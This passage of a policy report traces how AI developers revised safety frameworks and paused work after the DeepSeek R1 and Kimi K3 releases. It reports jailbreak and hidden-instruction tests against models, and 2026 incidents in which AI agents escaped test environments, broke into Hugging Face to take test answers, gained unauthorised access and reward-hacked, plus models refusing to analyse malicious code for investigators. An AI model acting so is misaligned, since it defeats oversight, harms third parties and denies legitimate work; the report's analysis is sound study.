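OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had rated o1 as a medium risk for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release under its old policy.

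OpenAI explained that the framework now covered only severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to deal with persuasion through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. According to Fortune (2025), European officials had made a similar change, making tests for disinformation voluntary instead of required. Persuasion also has no obvious connection with DeepSeek.

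The other changes went in both directions:

| Weaker or narrower | Stronger or more detailed |
|---|---|
| Removed persuasion | Made AI that speeds up AI research a category of its own |
| Moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further study | Required a report on whether safeguards work, in addition to one on abilities |
| Moved AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown to the same list | Counted publishing a model's weights as a change that can require new tests |
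| Gave less priority to safety drills | Promised to halt development of the most dangerous models until it had specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI also made automated tests the standard check so that testing could keep pace with more frequent releases. It would run slower expert studies only when the committee asked for them. This made the shorter testing reported that month part of its written policy. OpenAI attributed the faster pace to reasoning models, which it could improve with less training than before. It had already introduced that method with o1, so the change can be explained without R1.

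Some critics thought the new safeguards were too loosely defined. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's standard for models with high abilities "super vague" because it was unclear how sure the company had to be that a safeguard worked. A vague standard also weakens the conditions in the competitor clause, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has lowered a requirement it never stated precisely.

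### The case for a competitor clause

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their clauses with similar arguments. If an attacker can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing the same help may not make the world much safer. Anthropic wrote that the extra risk from lowering its safeguards would then be small. It promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

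Safeguards also require money and time, and they annoy legitimate users when they block harmless requests. A biologist whose questions keep setting off a filter may move to a less careful competitor. Neither company gives this as a reason in its framework, but Williams and colleagues think companies may worry about this disadvantage.

### GovAI's objections

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could reliably tell when its clause applied. It would have to show that the rival's model had crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not increase the total risk. Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not tell whether the model had crossed one.

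A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret. An outsider can see whether a model refuses a question, but not whether the developer monitors accounts and reports users to the police. A company under competitive pressure also has a reason to underestimate other companies' precautions and overestimate its own.

Lowering safeguards can also help an attacker who already has access to a dangerous model. The attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find an open model too hard to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone. The total risk stays the same only if none of this is true.

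Some risks grow with the number of users. Suppose DeepSeek has 20 million users and harms one in 100,000 of them, or 200 people, by giving dangerous health advice. A competitor has 400 million users and better safeguards, so it harms one in a million, or 400 people. If the competitor lowers its safeguards to DeepSeek's level, it harms 4,000 people, and the total rises from 600 to 4,200.

This objection applies less to OpenAI's clause than to the general idea. The clause covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, so OpenAI could not use it to justify worse health advice. But the objection could apply to a model that might escape human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so a company's carelessness adds to the risk even if a rival is also careless.

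Like Wallace and colleagues, Williams and colleagues warn that many small increases can add up. A single careless company could also set off a faster decline, because several competitors might use their clauses at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents it from falling to the rival's level, but still lets the least careful company determine how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

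Weakening a safeguard may also create legal risk, because a company that had already acknowledged the danger would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Google's pledge on weapons

On the day it published its second framework, Google also removed from its AI principles a 2018 promise not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage.

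James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They did not mention DeepSeek, but politicians and companies were citing R1 to make a similar argument that week.

Other American developers had already moved toward military work. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024. In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use Llama, and Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to them through the software company Palantir. Google was therefore catching up with its American competitors for military contracts, and R1 at most made its decision easier to defend.

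The removal was a lasting reduction in Google's commitments, so it counts as safety erosion under this report's definition. But it concerned which customers and uses Google would accept and did not change how Google tested its models for dangerous abilities.

### How easily R1's safeguards failed

A competitor clause applies only if the rival's safeguards are weak and its model is dangerously capable. Several tests showed that R1's safeguards were weak. The three described here all used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

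The technology company Cisco published its results on 31 January 2025. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, randomly selected 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They used a program to search automatically for wording that the model would respond to.

DeepSeek described its own test of R1 in a safety report that Guo and colleagues added to a later version of their paper. The company combined dangerous questions with jailbreak prompts and counted the unsafe answers. It tested R1 both alone and with the dangerous-content filter that DeepSeek runs on its own servers.

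The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the May 2025 update of R1 and published the results that September. It made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique.

| Test | Harmful requests that succeeded with R1 | With other models |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 100% | Llama 3.1 405B 96%, GPT-4o 86%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 64%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, o1-preview 26% |
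| DeepSeek | 86% alone, 4% with the filter | GPT-4o 30%, o1 12% |
| US government | 94% (May 2025 update) | American comparison models 8% |

The tests used different requests and attacks, so their percentages cannot be compared with each other. In each test, R1 without a filter did worse than every American model included. But Cisco's test also found weak safeguards in Meta's Llama, whose result differed from R1's by two requests out of 50.

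DeepSeek's filter made a large difference, but it does not cover downloaded copies of R1, so the 86% figure applies to them.

The government also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Its testers hid malicious instructions in the material an agent had to read. Agents based on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow those instructions. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, so it had an interest in a result unfavourable to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's own figures are consistent with its findings.

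### Whether R1 was dangerous enough

These tests measure how often a model complies, but not how useful its answers are. A model that answered every question about biological weapons with material from a school textbook would fail a jailbreak test completely, but it would give an attacker almost no help.

R1 was almost certainly less capable than the clauses require. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Those models were better than R1 overall, so if they had not crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold, the company could hardly argue that R1 had.

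The later tests by Wallace and colleagues are consistent with this. The updated R1, which they had not retrained, scored slightly below the retrained gpt-oss, which was itself below the threshold.

Amodei made the same distinction in a podcast interview in early February 2025. He said DeepSeek's model was worse at withholding rare information about biological weapons than any other model Anthropic had tested. But he did not think such models were dangerous in this way yet.

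R1 could have had more effect on policies that compare a model with what is publicly available. The September 2025 version of Google's policy allows weaker protection against the theft of a model's weights if the model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Anyone could already download R1, so protecting the weights of an equally capable model would achieve little. Google's best models were more capable than R1 by then, so the provision would have applied only to its less capable ones.

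### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause in response to R1 or any later model. OpenAI's policy requires it to announce such a decision publicly, so the lack of an announcement suggests it has not made one. The same inference is weaker for Google and Meta, which did not promise to announce such decisions.

In 2025, developers strengthened their most important safeguards against biological weapons. In May, Anthropic activated stricter protections, including programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High capability level for biology and released it with additional safeguards. In September, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

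These changes came after R1's release, when anyone could download a capable model with weak safeguards. If developers had concluded from R1 that their own precautions were pointless, they would have had little reason to add expensive new ones within months of its release.

OpenAI was still tightening its safeguards in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and required stronger protection. By then, OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

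### Anthropic's version 3.0

The largest retreat from a written commitment came 13 months after R1. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. That promise had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did.

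Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company would be safer if all took precautions but none can make that happen alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

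Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

The new policy also reverses the starting point. Under the old clause, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors' were weaker. It now begins with weaker requirements for future models and will adopt stronger ones in certain cases:

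| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

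The new starting point matters most when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Its promise to match them applies only if it has strong evidence, so when it is uncertain, the weaker requirements stay in place. Under the old policy, the strong safeguards would have remained in that situation.

The promises to delay also do not cover the case in which Anthropic has a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model.

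### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to convince others to act. Governments had begun to put competitiveness and economic growth before safety. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

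None of these reasons refers to DeepSeek. R1 may have contributed to the political change, since politicians used it as an argument against regulation, but the November 2024 election was a larger cause. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had still not happened a year after R1, so R1 cannot have been an example of it.

Even so, version 3.0 is consistent with a race to the bottom, because Anthropic weakened its commitments expecting competitors to be careless. The change is good evidence that competition weakened a major safety commitment, but it does little to show that R1 played a large part.

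### Critics and defenders of the change

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that breaking a promise to pause would have brought public anger and perhaps new regulation, and that a report admitting a high risk but defending the release would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

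They pointed out, however, that the old promise had been conditional. Anthropic had put its competitor clause in a footnote, and many people had thought the pledge to pause was binding. Some felt misled when Anthropic dropped the pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the new version of the policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

The best defence of version 3.0 is that it is more honest. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause. If it had kept the promise, it could have used the old clause to continue, and would have had a reason to describe a large increase in risk as small. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

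Anthropic also added new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks from other companies' models, its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report, whereas the old clause had no comparable check.

Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably because of these duties, and because Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also thought a company so worried about collective action should press harder for regulation.

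### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In May, it changed its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons to track the danger better. The new threshold seems higher, because a model must now be able to replace scarce, world-class experts, whereas before it only had to give significant help.

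In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeated that the feared situation had not yet arisen. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic published a risk report in August that estimated both the total risk from its models and how much they added to the risk from other companies' models. The trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

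The same report disclosed a lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been off for eleven months. The disclosure supports the argument that the new reports make Anthropic more open. It also shows that a policy's text is incomplete evidence about safety, because a developer can leave a written requirement unchanged while a safeguard is switched off.

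California's SB 53 now makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the new Californian and European rules. But a developer that lowered its safeguards under a published competitor clause could probably argue that it was still following its framework.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay its next model although its policy no longer promised a pause. It postponed training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The main training run would not begin before January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

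*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, acknowledged that commercial competition was driving a race to the bottom. Amodei argued that a leading company could counteract this by showing that responsible practices were possible, because other companies would then have to match them to attract employees and customers. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

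## How American developers reacted to Kimi K3 in 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, more than four times as many as R1. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. As in January 2025, a Chinese developer was offering a cheap, open model close to the best American ones. Over the following weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work. This counts against the idea that R1's release set off a race to the bottom, since K3's release should then have had a similar effect.

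### How close K3 came

On its Kimi website, Moonshot said that K3 "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in its tests. In one test, each model had up to 24 hours to speed up several pieces of low-level code for AI chips. K3 did about as well as Fable 5 and substantially better than GPT 5.6 Sol. K3 also ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, in a public ranking for front-end programming, according to ANI's *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026).

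Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. That probably understates the lead, because the American models on sale when K3 and R1 appeared were not the best that American companies had. OpenAI announced its next model, Astra, 17 days after K3 appeared, and it had announced o3 before R1 came out.

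Americans also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Moonshot attributed K3's progress to a new design and better training methods and data, which together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it had been for K2, its earlier model. Both could be true, since a model with an efficient design can still be trained on another model's outputs. If the accusation was right, K3 depended partly on American progress, and a slowdown in America would have slowed Moonshot too.

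### Launches, prices, weights and safeguards

There is no public evidence that an American developer brought a launch forward because of K3. The closest case is OpenAI's announcement of Astra on 2 August, which included ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Presenting those results would have been a good way to show that OpenAI was still ahead, but the company slowed Astra down five days later.

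As with R1, the earlier trend in prices makes it hard to say how much Kimi K3 contributed to American price cuts. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported that Moonshot and other Chinese companies were selling increasingly powerful models at sharply lower prices. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between models, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Still, American companies had a reason to charge less, and Tom's Hardware linked their 2026 price cuts to Chinese models in general.

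K3 did not lead OpenAI or Anthropic to publish the weights of their best models. OpenAI had released its open-weight gpt-oss models a year earlier, a step that R1 probably encouraged.

K3 gave American companies a better excuse than R1 had to weaken their safeguards. Unlike R1, K3 may well have been capable enough to trigger OpenAI's competitor clause, since OpenAI had treated one of its own products as high-risk for biology a year earlier. Anyone who downloaded K3 could also train away its refusals. OpenAI's policy required it to announce any use of the clause, but it made no such announcement.

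American companies were also losing some use of their models because of strict safeguards. Hall reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to investigate with American models. The models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere. His argument is strongest for abilities that open models already have. It does not apply to an American agent that breaks into other companies' computers during a test, because the release of a Chinese model does not reduce that danger.

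### K3 as an argument against safety rules

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, used K3 to criticise American regulation, much as he had used R1. He called the Chinese gains "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." This time he could point to a real restriction, because according to Reuters the American government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns a month before K3's launch.

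Chow describes three questions that officials in Washington faced after K3: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad. Their answers to the first two could lead to more government control. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed restrictions on Chinese models.

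In September, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, telling reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Sacks had argued against regulation in July on the grounds that China was catching up. The two men supported the same policy with opposite estimates of the American lead, so the policy probably doesn't depend on the lead. The same week as his remarks, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers.

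### The incidents of mid-2026

The incident with the greatest effect took place in July, when several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026) that the models took answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that examined the case, attributed the models' behaviour to a drive for high scores rather than a long-term plan.

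Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside tester's environment mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The British AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test.

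Anthropic's account also gives unusually direct evidence that speed had weakened a safeguard. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the publicly available Claude models tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Anthropic suspected that similar flaws had contributed to its real incidents.

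K3 cannot have caused this problem, because the checks had fallen behind at least three months before its release. But a company that creates training tasks faster than it can check them is putting speed ahead of care, and pressure from American rivals is a plausible reason.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity level in its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model at this level can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. More delays followed the announcement.

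| Announced in 2026 | What the company slowed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, OpenAI | Some internal work on Astra, and its wider release | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities |
| 31 August, Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks, and some hacking tests | Unauthorised access during tests |
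| 25 September, OpenAI | Training of its latest models, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards | An agent's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September |
| 28 September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Main training run of its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

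OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the reasons for the August pause, and none of them concerns a competitor. The company also started to rewrite its safety framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The rewrite could loosen the framework or tighten it, but OpenAI's practice was becoming stricter in the meantime.

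OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If a company monitored everything on a fixed number of chips, it could do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much work as before. A company trying to match its least careful rival would not give up that much computing capacity.

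The pauses were limited, however. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that the September pause affected only internal development, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra early that month, only about four weeks after it first slowed the model down.

### Amodei's call for slower progress

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage, and he thought that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

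Amodei did not propose a halt. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

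Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 researchers could study real cases of such behaviour, and he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied "Dario is right". Altman also agreed, and promised in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk promised nothing specific. Five days later, Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that neither man had defended the idea after Trump attacked it.

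Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. It has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presented the wait as a small first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

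### Did the incidents outweigh competition?

The dates and stated reasons suggest that the incidents caused the slowdowns. Every delay by OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November followed a break-in, an escape or a worrying test result, except Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei described as a precaution.

This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a high risk of disaster can make the leader pause. After July 2026, American companies could no longer easily believe that their models were too weak to cause a disaster. A company that lost control of its agents also risked losing customers and staff and facing government action.

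Pressure from staff was particularly important. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Companies that compete for researchers can therefore have a commercial reason to be careful.

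But the companies responded to the incidents differently. In mid-August, Anthropic still said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed its planned safeguards. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training. Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who had warned about a race in January 2025, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

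### Did companies slow down because their rivals would?

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose the incidents convince both companies that racing alone is dangerous and so worth only 2. A company that expects its rival to slow down now does better by slowing down too, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

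On this view, the incidents made an agreement possible, but each company still needed to know what the other was doing. Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide that information.

The early pauses do not fit this explanation well. OpenAI paused in August while Anthropic was publicly arguing that it did not need to. According to 智东西, Altman thought the industry would eventually have to cooperate on common safety standards, but OpenAI would act alone until then. Anthropic's delay in November did not depend on its rivals either. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would give up half of a three-month lead.

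Companies therefore seem willing to take short, partial pauses alone, but they still want others to join anything larger. Amodei's limits on the pace of progress depended on agreement between companies. Anthropic's earlier proposal for a pause also required leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

### Did the warnings serve commercial interests?

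Critics in both countries suspected the companies of acting in their own interest. Global Times quoted Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing research institute, who thought the leading American companies were trying to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Large companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than small ones. Zhang also noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public and could present slower revenue growth as responsible behaviour.

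Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. In November, Stokel-Walker pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) that large American companies were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were reducing their commercial advantage.

The critics are right that the interest exists. Amodei's essay supported chip export controls and stronger measures against distillation, which would both hold back Chinese competitors. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), mocked OpenAI's pause as the latest American fashion for showing off a model's power.

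But several facts count against commercial interest as the main explanation:

- **Timing.** Amodei had supported chip controls since at least January 2025, and Anthropic had asked for mandatory safety tests in June 2026, before K3.
- **Cost.** AI shares fell after his September essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale, according to Martin.
- **Outside evidence.** The British government institute reported one of the incidents itself, and independent groups reviewed the break-in at Hugging Face.
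- **Conduct.** Global Times relayed a report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, but the company had paused some training for several weeks.

The evidence on cost is mixed, because Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its longest delay, less than two weeks after the shares began trading. Global Times also has its own interest, because the Chinese government promotes Chinese open models.

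A conflict of interest is a better reason to distrust companies to write the rules than to dismiss the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He concluded that companies should not regulate themselves, whereas Sacks used a similar suspicion to argue against regulation.

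Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic's lead pushes rivals to build dangerous AI sooner, even if they also copy its safety practices, as Amodei hopes. He thinks those practices are still far from adequate. He agreed with Amodei, however, that the United States was far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

### Why K3 is an imperfect second test

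K3's release and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the same month, so their effects are hard to separate. If, for example, K3 alone would have led a company to cut two weeks from its testing and the incidents alone would have led it to add four, an outsider would see two extra weeks and might conclude that K3 had no effect. The slowdown shows that any pressure from K3 was weaker than the reasons for caution, but it doesn't rule out that pressure.

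The models had also changed since January 2025, when American companies sold systems that mostly answered questions. By mid-2026, their agents could break into other companies' computers, and AI was doing part of the work of building new AI. Both rushing a model and falling behind competitors therefore carried greater risks for a company than they had after R1.

The political and legal situation was different too. The government had just forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and California's SB 53 was in force. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, so K3 could not have caused this. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, which gave them reasons to grow quickly and to avoid another public accident.

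K3 was also less novel than R1. American companies had been competing with cheap Chinese models for 18 months, and had already lowered prices and revised their safety policies after R1. Those changes may partly explain why they seemed to react calmly to K3.
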